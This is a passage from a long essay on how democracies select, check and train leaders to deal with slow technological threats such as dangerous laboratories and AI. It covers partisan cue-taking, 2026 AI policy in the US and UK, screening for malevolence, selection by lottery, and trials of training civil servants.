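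The bigger problem with the Montreal Protocol as a model is that the parties were not fighting over it. Reagan's opponents were in his own cabinet, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. He showed that a president can overrule his own side when the other party already agrees and the main producer has changed its position, but he did not have to win over an opposition that gained by resisting him.

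### Warnings from an unexpected side

Reagan may still have had an advantage that a keener regulator would have lacked. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, argued that voters learn more from a leader who acts against type. Suppose a voter thinks there is a probability *p* that a threat is real. If the leader would call for limits with probability *a* when it is real and *b* when it is not, the voter who hears the call should now believe in the threat with probability

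*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose *p*, the voter's initial estimate of the chance that the threat is real, is 30%. A leader who likes regulation might call for limits 90% of the time if the threat is real and 60% of the time if it is not, so the call raises the voter's estimate only to 39%. A leader who dislikes regulation might call for limits 50% of the time if the threat is real and 5% of the time if it is not, so the same call raises the estimate to 81%.

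Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found some support for this in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*. Of the corrections of false climate claims they showed to Americans, those from Republicans were the most persuasive. Thatcher seems to have understood that Conservatives also needed a reason to see the cause as their own. In the Channel 4 interview she cited Benjamin Disraeli's public health law and the Clean Air Act of the 1950s, both passed under Conservative governments.

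So leaders probably can move their own side more easily on a threat that the other side raised first, but by the same numbers, the leader who dislikes regulation stays silent about half of all real threats. The argument also assumes that supporters keep trusting the leader. Turnbull's colleagues decided he had sided with Labor and removed him before he could persuade anyone.

### AI and the American parties

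AI is not yet a typical partisan issue in the United States. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The overall margin of error was 2.9 points, and it was wider for Republicans alone, so it is likely but not certain that most Republicans held this view. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Neither party had an advantage on the issue, since 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

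The 22-point gap may be an early sign of a partisan divide over AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The two polls asked different questions, though, so comparing them cannot show that the parties' supporters have moved apart.

Politicians have mostly divided over who should make the rules for AI. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Opponents, including seventeen Republican governors, wanted states to remain free to protect their residents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court,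 and gave much the same reason as the bill's supporters.

Democrats have not been united either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 because it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He signed a less strict one a year later.

Two groups spending on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections also planned to help candidates in both parties. Leading the Future, which wants one national set of rules instead of many state ones, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donors on each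 side had a commercial interest in the rules. Such money can put pressure on legislators as party discipline does, because even those in safe seats have to worry about a well-funded primary rival.

Trump's statements on AI risk changed over the autumn. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust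 regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

He repeatedly gave competition with China as a reason. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also cite it as his reason for opposing a slowdown. They report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. He changed more in how far he acknowledged a danger. About half of Republicans evidently either had not taken their cue from the "hoax" remark two weeks earlier or had made up their minds before it. The poll ended too soon to show whether they followed his move towards guardrails, but repeating it could.

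### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. To explain why, he quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham also said that some people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to step in.

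Burnham set out four principles, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes as guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes. He wants the G20 countries to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027.

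Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for such a bill, and the government had replied by stressing the role of existing regulators. The government has set no timetable for legislation. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that, as of late September, Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration on human control of AI.

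There is a good case for this order. American and Chinese companies lead the field, and a law that applied only in Britain might do little to change how they build their models. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had warned in July that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulated (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*), and an international agreement would partly address her concern. But waiting also spares the government a decision that may divide its own members. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. A British government with a majority can pass a bill over the opposition's objections, so party conflict at home is not enough to explain the delay.

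Burnham tried to keep support across parties. He credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with setting up the AI Security Institute, and he borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. Unlike Biden's order, the institute has outlasted a change of governing party. Because a Conservative raised the threat first, it may have been easier for Labour to keep the institute without a dispute, and it is harder for Conservatives to treat the subject as a Labour cause.

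### How party competition can help

A leader who could silence the opposition would avoid all these difficulties but create worse ones. In a democracy, an opposition party has a strong motive to expose a lie like the Soviet one about Sverdlovsk. It may also act first on a neglected threat, as when Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator, proposed the pandemic flu funding that the Senate adopted before George W. Bush made his request.

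Political competition also seems to improve ordinary policy. Timothy Besley, Torsten Persson and Daniel Sturm (2010), in *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, studied US states after federal voting-rights laws weakened one-party rule in the South. States with more competition had lower taxes, spent more of their budgets on things like roads, and grew faster. Economic growth differs greatly from laboratory safety, but a party that can lose an election has more reason to correct its mistakes in either field.

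Opposition parties can also warn of threats that do not exist. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in nuclear missiles. The United States was well ahead, but President Dwight Eisenhower could not easily prove it without revealing what American spy planes had photographed. Kennedy won and expanded the American missile force. Voters can rely on party competition to expose an error only if someone outside the government can check the facts. This is one reason to want the independent AI evaluations that Burnham proposed.

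Competition between parties helps most when they accept that a danger is real and compete to deal with it. In 2006 David Cameron, leader of the Conservative opposition, called for a law to cut Britain's carbon emissions. The Labour government did not want to look less green than the Conservatives, and it passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs voting against. The agreement between the parties survived several changes of prime minister and a change of governing party. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Act, arguing that its targets made energy too expensive.

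## Choosing better leaders

Elections and party conflict limit every leader, but some people may make better use of the freedom that remains. Dror thought that countries could deliberately find more such people. Whether a new method of choosing leaders would help depends partly on how well current methods work.

### Who enters politics now

Economists have had reason to expect politics to attract less able people, because able people can earn more in other jobs. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in Sweden, where the armed forces tested about 90% of young men, nearly all at 18 or 19. A written test measured intelligence. Psychologists then interviewed men with at least middling results and scored their leadership potential, which covered social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. The researchers matched the scores of men born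 between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who had run for municipal or national office.

Mayors scored 1.3 points above the average man for intelligence on a scale from 1 to 9, and members of parliament scored 1.6 points above him. Mayors also scored more than a point above him for leadership. Their scores matched those of chief executives in companies with 25 to 250 employees. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, and their fathers' incomes were close to those of the population as a whole, so family privilege does not explain their high scores.

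These results count against the idea that democracies generally elect mediocre people, but they are much weaker evidence about how well leaders handle slow threats. The leadership interview was meant to find army officers. Emotional stability may help a president in a missile crisis, but nobody asked the recruits whether they changed their minds when the evidence changed or cared about people not yet born. Intelligence is probably more relevant, since people with higher test scores made somewhat more accurate predictions in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, though those predictions were mostly about events only months away.

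Finnish military tests come closer to measuring the right qualities. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen et al., 2025) used them to compare male local councillors with other men on several traits, including deliberation, a preference for thinking ahead and planning before acting. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average councillor scored higher than about 67% of men on wanting to take charge, but higher than only about 57% on deliberation. Losing candidates scored barely above the population average on deliberation, so Finnish voters may favour planners slightly more than parties do when they nominate candidates. Councillors also scored well on honesty, although the test relied on self-reports, such as whether they would return extra change to a shop.

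### Better-informed voters and less money

Dror wanted to reform elections so that voters would know enough about candidates to choose well. If voters could see how a candidate had handled earlier warnings, they could reward good judgment before it was needed. The evidence on whether such information changes votes is discouraging. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) combined coordinated trials and found no overall sign that typical non-partisan campaigns affected how people voted. The trials took place in six developing countries, according to William & Mary, the university where two of the researchers worked.

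Voters sometimes respond to damaging information that is widely broadcast. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that Brazilian mayors were less likely to win re-election if government audits revealed corruption before the vote, especially in places with local radio. But nobody can measure foresight the way auditors count missing money. A candidate's voting record on laboratory safety would be useful to journalists, though most candidates have never faced such a vote.

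Dror also wanted to neutralise the influence of money on elections. This could widen the choice of candidates and free leaders from donors who profit from a dangerous technology. Sweden comes close to this, since taxpayers fund most campaigning through the parties, and the vast majority of municipal candidates who campaign for personal votes spend less than $600. But Sweden also pays its mayors well, and its parties promote able people, so low spending may have little to do with the quality of its politicians.

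Brazil provides a better test because it introduced limits on mayoral campaign spending that were stricter in some towns than in others. *Money and Politics* (Avis et al., 2022) found that stricter limits attracted more candidates and less wealthy ones, and made it harder for sitting mayors to win reelection. Education and health services did not measurably improve in the short run. Spending limits can also restrict political speech, which is why the US Supreme Court struck them down in 1976.

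### Health and fitness

Under Dror's code of ethics, leaders should step down, temporarily or permanently, if their physicians and spiritual advisers judge that illness has impaired them. But leaders choose their own physicians. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, and his wife and doctor hid its seriousness while the Senate debated whether the United States should join the League of Nations. French president François Mitterrand's doctor, Claude Gubler, signed reassuring health bulletins for years while treating him for cancer.

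The US Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president who cannot do the job, but they have never used this power. Cabinet members owe their posts to the president, so an independent medical panel that reports to the legislature would have less reason than they do to stay silent about a president's incapacity.

Such a panel should judge whether a leader can do the work, without excluding people for having had an illness. In *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* (2006), three psychiatrists concluded from biographies that 18 of 37 presidents had probably had a psychiatric disorder at some time, including Abraham Lincoln, who suffered from depression. Medical checks would also do nothing about a healthy leader who ignores warnings.

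### Screening for malevolence

The United States screens the military personnel who handle nuclear weapons for medical and psychological reliability, but not the president, who can order them to fire. Althaus and Baumann want to develop tests for malevolence and use them to screen people seeking very powerful positions. They compare this to the process for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators may interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and review psychiatric records.

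Even a good test would make many mistakes, because few candidates are malevolent. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 16 candidates and wrongly flag 49.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not malevolent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

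The chance that a flagged candidate really is malevolent is

(0.8 × 20) / (0.8 × 20 + 0.05 × 980) = 16 / 65 ≈ 25%

Three out of four flagged candidates would therefore not be malevolent. It would be unjust to tell the public that these people are dangerous, or to ban them from office on this evidence alone. A ban would still benefit the public somewhat, because it would reduce the share of malevolent people among the remaining candidates from 2% to about 0.4% and leave 931 decent candidates. The case for a ban is weaker when only two candidates remain and each has millions of supporters.

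A flag could instead lead to a closer investigation. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 13 malevolent candidates and 2 or 3 others would fail both, so about 84% of those who failed twice would be malevolent. But the tests' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who can charm one interviewer can probably charm another. The seven malevolent candidates who passed at least one test could also advertise the result.

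Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that existing questionnaires and interviews are easy to cheat. If self-controlled candidates learned the right answers and the test caught only 20% of the malevolent, it would flag 53 people, of whom only 4 were malevolent. Of the people it cleared, 1.7% would be malevolent, hardly better than with no test. Former colleagues are harder to coach, but a manipulative person may have fooled or bribed them. Brain scans might one day be harder to cheat, although Althaus and Baumann recognise the ethical problem of judging people by their brains instead of their behaviour.

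Whoever controlled the test would also control who could run. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia whose supposed symptoms included a desire to reform society. In Iran, a council of clerics and lawyers vets presidential candidates, and in 2021 it approved 7 of the 592 people who had registered. Independent scientists and courts could supervise a test in a democracy, but a malevolent government would have a strong reason to replace them. Screening is easier to defend for appointed posts, such as the head of a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, because rejected candidates can appeal and find other work.

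### Selection by a party

Parties already screen candidates, and doing so requires no law banning anyone. Singapore's People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, invites promising people to tea, interviews them several times and has given them psychological tests. Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, wrote in *From Third World to First* (2000) that he adopted the tests partly because the Apollo 13 astronauts had stayed so calm when their spacecraft failed, though he did not consider the test results conclusive.

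Singapore plans far ahead. In 2019 its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, said that protecting the coast from rising seas might cost 100 billion Singapore dollars or more over a century. This is weak evidence that the tests work, because a party that expects to stay in power has good reason to plan, whoever it selects. The tests also do not screen out everyone who later breaks the law. In 2024 a court jailed a former transport minister, S. Iswaran, for accepting valuable gifts and obstructing justice.

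The main danger is that senior politicians choose people who resemble them. A party can test for intelligence and calm and still end up with a cabinet where nobody questions its favourite technology. Electoral competition reduces this danger, because a party that selects badly can lose. In Sweden, Dal Bó and colleagues found that parties seemed more inclined to put abler candidates higher on their lists in municipalities with closer elections.

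### Promotion through graded offices

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends China's more demanding system for selecting leaders in *The China Model* (2015). Chinese officials usually run a county or city, then a province, before they join the national leadership. Bell argues that this lets the Communist Party judge their ability, social skills and virtue over decades, whereas an inexperienced candidate can win a national election with a good campaign. He acknowledges that the system suffers from corruption, rigidity and doubts about its legitimacy.

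The evidence on whether China's political system promotes the best officials is mixed. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that economic growth improved provincial leaders' chances of promotion more when they had connections to top politicians.

Slow threats pose a worse problem, because an official who hopes for promotion in four years needs results that superiors can see by then, much as a mayor needs results before an election. Stricter laboratory inspections produce no such results, and bad news can end a career. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. Promotion also stops being a check once someone reaches the top, and China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018.

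A country can value experience in lower offices without giving up elections. In Sweden, 72% of the members of parliament elected in 2010 had at some point won a seat on a municipal council. Voters could give similar weight to how a candidate for national office handled a local flood or epidemic.

### Selection by lot

Unlike a lottery, all these methods give the winners reason to think they are exceptional, which may be bad for people who already think so. Venice combined lotteries with votes to choose its head of state, the doge. From 1718 the University of Basel narrowed the candidates for a professorship to two or three and then drew lots, to stop powerful families from controlling appointments. But the draw could reject a strong candidate, as it did twice with the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli before he took a post in St Petersburg.

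In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) tested the Basel method on 864 students in Zurich. They divided the students into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a general knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the student with the best score became leader. In another third, the researchers drew the leader by lot from the top three scorers, and in the rest they drew from all six members. The leader then divided money among the group, with options ranging from equal shares to 37 times as much for the leader as for each follower.

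Among leaders who overestimated their quiz scores, 11 of the 28 who won outright chose one of the two selfish options, compared with 3 of the 25 who were picked by a draw from the top three. When the researchers asked other students what division would be fair, few approved of the selfish options, however the leader was chosen, so the winners were not simply taking what people thought they had earned.

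But less confident leaders showed the opposite pattern. In the researchers' model, their chance of a selfish choice was 55% after the draw from the top three and 15% after open competition. Over all leaders, the method of selection made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues treat underconfident leaders' behaviour as outside their question because they define hubris as something only overconfident people can have. Citizens would still care, since they lose the same amount whichever kind of leader takes the money. The draw also produced less able leaders, who beat their followers by about half as many correct answers as the outright winners did.

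Students who divide a small sum once are also in a very different position from a president with an army. A stronger argument for lotteries, which Althaus and Baumann point out, is that fierce competition for power may favour the ruthless, while people chosen at random are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the population. Dror suggested trying a lottery for part of a future global authority, at first only as an advisory body, to reduce the number of "power-hungry manipulative" politicians. Starting with an advisory role is sensible because a randomly chosen panel could question a government about its laboratories without having to run them, whereas voters could not remove a randomly chosen president at the next election.

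### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper thought all such proposals start from the wrong question. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that Plato had misled political thinkers by asking who should rule. Popper thought everyone would answer "the best" or "the wisest", and then have little reason to limit that ruler's power. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, in his view, so it was foolish to rely on finding excellent ones. He valued democracy most for letting people remove a government without bloodshed.

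Popper also doubted that any institution could reliably pick outstanding leaders. Those in authority tend to choose people who obey and believe them, and so pass over the independent thinkers a country most needs. This fits the worries about Singapore and China, and would apply equally to a committee that selected leaders for their concern about future generations.

One reply is that institutions depend on the people who run them. George Washington gave up the US presidency after two terms although no law required it, and his example held for more than a century. In Germany, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and a month later signed the emergency decree that suspended basic rights. Popper accepted part of this point, comparing institutions to fortresses, which need both a good design and a good garrison.

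In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The constitution let legislators overrule him, and within about three hours 190 of them had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to do so. Popper's kind of safeguard worked, but it also depended on how individuals acted, since some legislators had to climb a fence to get in and many soldiers were reluctant to use force.

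Popper's answer, making sure bad leaders can be removed, is incomplete for slow technological threats, because by the time the damage appears, removing them may be too late. Safeguards against these threats therefore have to limit leaders' decisions in advance.

### An office with emergency powers

Dror accepted that dangerous technologies call for more powerful leaders and that this makes bad leaders more dangerous, but he feared that narrow legal oversight would delay urgent action. Suppose a country creates a commissioner who can close any laboratory or shut down any AI system immediately. A supporter of careful selection would want the commissioner to have passed thorough background checks and to have a long record of sound decisions. A follower of Popper would want every order to include published reasons and a second official's signature, and to expire within days unless the legislature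 renewed it.

In the screening example, where 2% of possible commissioners are malevolent, the hypothetical test would reduce the chance of appointing one to about 1 in 230. If two unscreened officials had to agree instead, the chance that both were malevolent would be 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. That figure holds only if different people appoint them, since a malevolent commissioner would choose a willing partner.

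Requiring a second signature makes it more likely that a necessary order will be blocked. If each official independently and wrongly refuses one necessary order in ten, a single official would block 10% of them and two would block 19%. A malevolent official could also obstruct orders from either post. One solution is to let the commissioner act alone for 48 hours and require other people's agreement after that. The commissioner's character would then matter most during those two days and for any order whose effects nobody could reverse. Closing a laboratory for a weekend is usually reversible, unless it ruins the only batch of a vaccine. Releasing a modified organism into the wild may be permanent, so the law should require the second signature for that from the start.

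## Training and preparing leaders

Training could reach leaders already in office, whereas better selection would take years to change who those leaders are. Training also doesn't stop anyone from running.

Suppose a health minister spends two days learning how laboratories handle dangerous viruses, and gives the course top marks. This shows that she liked it. To show that it made her a better leader, her teachers would need evidence on four points:

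1. The course changed the quality it aimed at. She can now recognise a safety record that is too short to prove much, and has not just learned the right phrases.
2. The change lasted until she needed it, perhaps years later.
3. It works on people who hold power. Students may learn things that a busy minister with a settled view would not.
4. It altered her decisions. She may understand the danger perfectly and still approve an unsafe laboratory because her party wants the jobs.

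### Dror's proposal

Dror proposes "priming" politicians, by which he means openly telling them about the tasks ahead and the qualities they need. Psychologists usually use the word for a cue that influences people without their noticing. Dror believes that many politicians would improve if they saw the need and had the will, but that they get almost no encouragement. He thinks the subject is often taboo because people assume that winning an election proves the winner qualified. He also recommends mentoring, stronger advisory staffs and much more ambitious university courses.

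Robison objects that Dror also believes a politician's core attributes are largely fixed. If so, telling a timid minister that she needs courage won't make her braver. The best reply is that Dror asks for skills and knowledge as well, which people can acquire at any age. He thinks scientific literacy is not hard to gain once a leader sees the need for it.

Personality traits can also change somewhat. Brent Roberts and colleagues (2017) combined 207 studies and found that therapy and similar treatments changed traits by about a third of a standard deviation over an average of 24 weeks. The largest changes were in emotional stability. But most of these people had sought help, and a minister who ignores distant threats may not need more emotional stability.

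### Teaching officials to reason about causes

Some of the most careful trials took place in Pakistan. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) taught causal reasoning to a group drawn from about 200 people they call deputy ministers. These were civil servants, not elected politicians, as the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* makes clear. They had just entered the service through an exam that about 15,000 people take each year.

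Each official asked for either a textbook on causal reasoning or a self-help book. A lottery weighted towards their choice then decided which one they received. This let the researchers compare officials who had wanted the same book but received different ones. Both groups wrote essays about their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed how to use it at work. The best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

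About six months after the books arrived, the officials chose between computer labs and treatment for intestinal worms for a small town's schools. The researchers recommended the computers, so that anyone who only wanted to please them would choose those. Everyone then read a summary of a long trial in which deworming had raised children's later hourly earnings by 13%. Among the officials who had studied causal reasoning, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the others did not respond to the evidence. The trained officials also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own later exams in research methods and public policy.

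The course therefore seems to have changed the officials' reasoning for at least several months. But the choice of project was an exercise, not an official decision, and the officials were at the start of their careers.

The officials also became more responsive to a summary that contained a mistake. In the version printed in the 2021 draft, they read that deworming led to "up to 3 additional years of schooling", but in the original Kenyan trial, the two to three additional years were years of deworming treatment. The experiment tested whether officials would follow evidence, but not whether they would notice errors in how it was reported.

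A bigger problem for technological risk is that the course might lead ministers to dismiss evidence that doesn't come from randomised trials. After the course, officials were willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial of deworming, and half as much on data that only compared schools with and without it. That is sensible for deworming, which researchers can give to some schools and not others. But nobody can run such a trial on engineered pandemics, so a minister will never have much better evidence than accident records and near misses.

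### Lessons in empathy

The same researchers also tried to teach empathy, which is closer to a moral quality. In *Training Effective Altruism*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022) randomly divided 213 new officials into four groups. One watched a lecture on why empathy is useful, one watched a lecture on how to develop it, one learned about both, and one watched a lecture on macroeconomics. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, but the lecture on usefulness appealed largely to self-interest. Its main message was that showing empathy is right and also improves one's own performance.

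Officials who heard this message scored 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher on altruism. They volunteered more in poor schools, and their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. Officials who were told that people can develop empathy showed no such gains, and afterwards they rated helping others as less important. This is a small reason for caution about the priming Dror describes, which also relies on telling people that they can improve.

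A year later, the officials sent their annual budget recommendations to the finance ministry. Those who had learned that empathy was useful were at least 50% more likely to favour social policies and recommended more than four times as much additional funding for them. These were real recommendations, but the effect appeared only among those who had also won a book on empathy in a lottery, so it depends on a small part of the 213 officials. The abstract of the journal version, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), does not mention the budgets.

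The book was *Mindsight*, which had also served as the placebo in the trial on causal reasoning. The researchers found that it had no effect without the lecture, so it may still have been a fair placebo. But each trial studied recruits from a single unnamed year during the pandemic, and many of the same people may have been in both, so the trials may not be two independent successes.

Empathy may also favour people an official can meet, and the trial did not test whether the officials cared more about people not yet born. Money for orphanages could even come out of the budget for a vaccine stockpile.

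### Giving leaders the findings

Dos Passos and Cubillos, who studied Brazil's science-trained mayors, suggested that giving politicians research findings might work as well as electing scientists. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of giving findings to elected mayors. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which several studies had found made people more likely to pay. They asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their town sent such letters. About 32% of towns whose mayors were not invited sent them, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

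Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and those who did may have been keener on new policies anyway. The fair comparison is therefore between everyone who received an invitation and everyone who did not. If the session affected only those who attended, an effect of 10 points on them implies a difference between the two groups of about

0.38 × 10 ≈ 4 points

This trial meets the tests of power, duration and decisions better than those in Pakistan. But the mayors gained knowledge rather than a lasting quality of mind. The policy was also cheap, simple and likely to bring in money quickly. Mayors who could not run again were just as likely to adopt it as those who could, perhaps because all mayors want tax revenue. Vivalt and Coville (2023) point out in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that the mayors also received template letters, so convenience may have encouraged adoption.

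Leaders also have to judge how far a new finding should change their minds. A standard rule for this is

new belief = old belief + *k* × (finding − old belief)

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of its variance and the finding's. Suppose a minister expects new air filters to reduce laboratory accidents by 20%, and a study reports a reduction of 60%. If the study is as precise as her own belief, *k* is 1/2 and she should now expect 40%. If its variance is nine times as large, *k* is 1/10 and she should expect only 24%.

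Vivalt and Coville tested whether people follow this rule at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, with participants including mid-level government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. People paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was and responded more strongly to good news than to bad. Their estimates of a programme's effect could end up almost 10% higher than the standard rule implies, and the range they considered plausible was 31% too narrow. The researchers' biases did not differ significantly from the officials', so scientific training may not remove them.

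Better briefings might help more than a course. People paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw an equivalent margin of error. An adviser could tell a minister that there were "no accidents in 30 laboratory-years" rather than "no accidents on record", so that she could see without training that 30 is a small number.

### Teaching people to forecast

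The best evidence that a short course can improve a skill comes from forecasting. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers about 45 minutes of training and then scored their predictions of world events for months. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, but they were not political leaders.

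The training described in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) taught people to start from how often similar things have happened. The paper uses Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003 as an example. By its count, 3 of 18 Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so an analyst could have started from 17% instead of near certainty. The analyst would then need to adjust that figure, probably upward, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

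Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)² if it happens, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 and one of 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the tournament's second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
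|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of the previous year's best | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training made forecasters more accurate, and Chang and colleagues found that the benefit lasted over four years, with improvements of 6% to 11%. Working in a team helped more, and the best forecasters did better still when they worked together. A prime minister may therefore gain more from hiring a good team than from taking the training herself, if she listens to the team. The average question stayed open for only 102 days, so the results provide little evidence about whether training or teamwork helps people foresee dangers decades away.

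### Arguing for people not yet born

In Future Design, a method the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed in Japan, people argue as members of a future generation. On the Future Design Research Center's website, Saijo traces the method to a dinner in March 2012, after he had presented a way of solving social dilemmas at the University of Massachusetts. One guest remarked that his solution left out future people, and another told him that the Iroquois made important decisions by imagining themselves seven generations ahead.

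*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* describes the first experiment, by Kamijo and colleagues. Each group of three people stood for one generation and had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. The sustainable option won in 28% of ordinary groups and in 60% of groups where one member represented future generations.

That is a large effect for such a small change, but the stakes were low and the representatives may have felt obliged to argue as the researchers expected. The method also gives people a role, which won't necessarily change how much they care about the future after it ends. This may not matter if a cabinet can assign the role at every meeting, regardless of its members' personal qualities.

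Saijo's team also tried the method with residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, residents who discussed policy as themselves largely followed the town's existing approach. Those who spoke for future generations started from the kind of town they wanted and took on harder problems. In interviews six months later, quoted in the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*, this second group said they had been able to see the big picture and reconcile the interests of present and future generations.

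The difference between the groups' discussions is some evidence, but the interviews contain only participants' praise. Yahaba's government later adopted Future Design for its own planning, which brings the method closer to people with power. A comparison with similar towns would show whether Yahaba's policies became more far-sighted.

### Rehearsing a disaster

A simulation can make a remote danger vivid and reveal gaps in a plan. Ronald Reagan had experiences close to what Dror recommends. In March 1982 he watched an exercise in which red dots marking Soviet nuclear strikes spread across a map of the United States. The next year he saw *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". But he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the exercise, so these experiences may only have strengthened that wish.

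Two pandemic exercises show how the benefits of training can disappear. In January 2017, a week before Donald Trump took office, outgoing officials took members of his incoming team through an imaginary influenza pandemic. Politico reported in March 2020 that about two thirds of those members had since left the administration. In Britain, ministers and officials took part in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016 and learned that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise produced 22 recommendations, but the government had completed only eight by June 2020.

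Similar exercises now exist for AI. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies that compete to build advanced systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 games. It reports what tended to happen in play, such as races between rivals, but does not test whether players later made different decisions at work. The designers' assumptions also affect what players learn, since players will probably conclude that cooperation is beneficial if the rules reward it.

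### AI courses and schools for politicians

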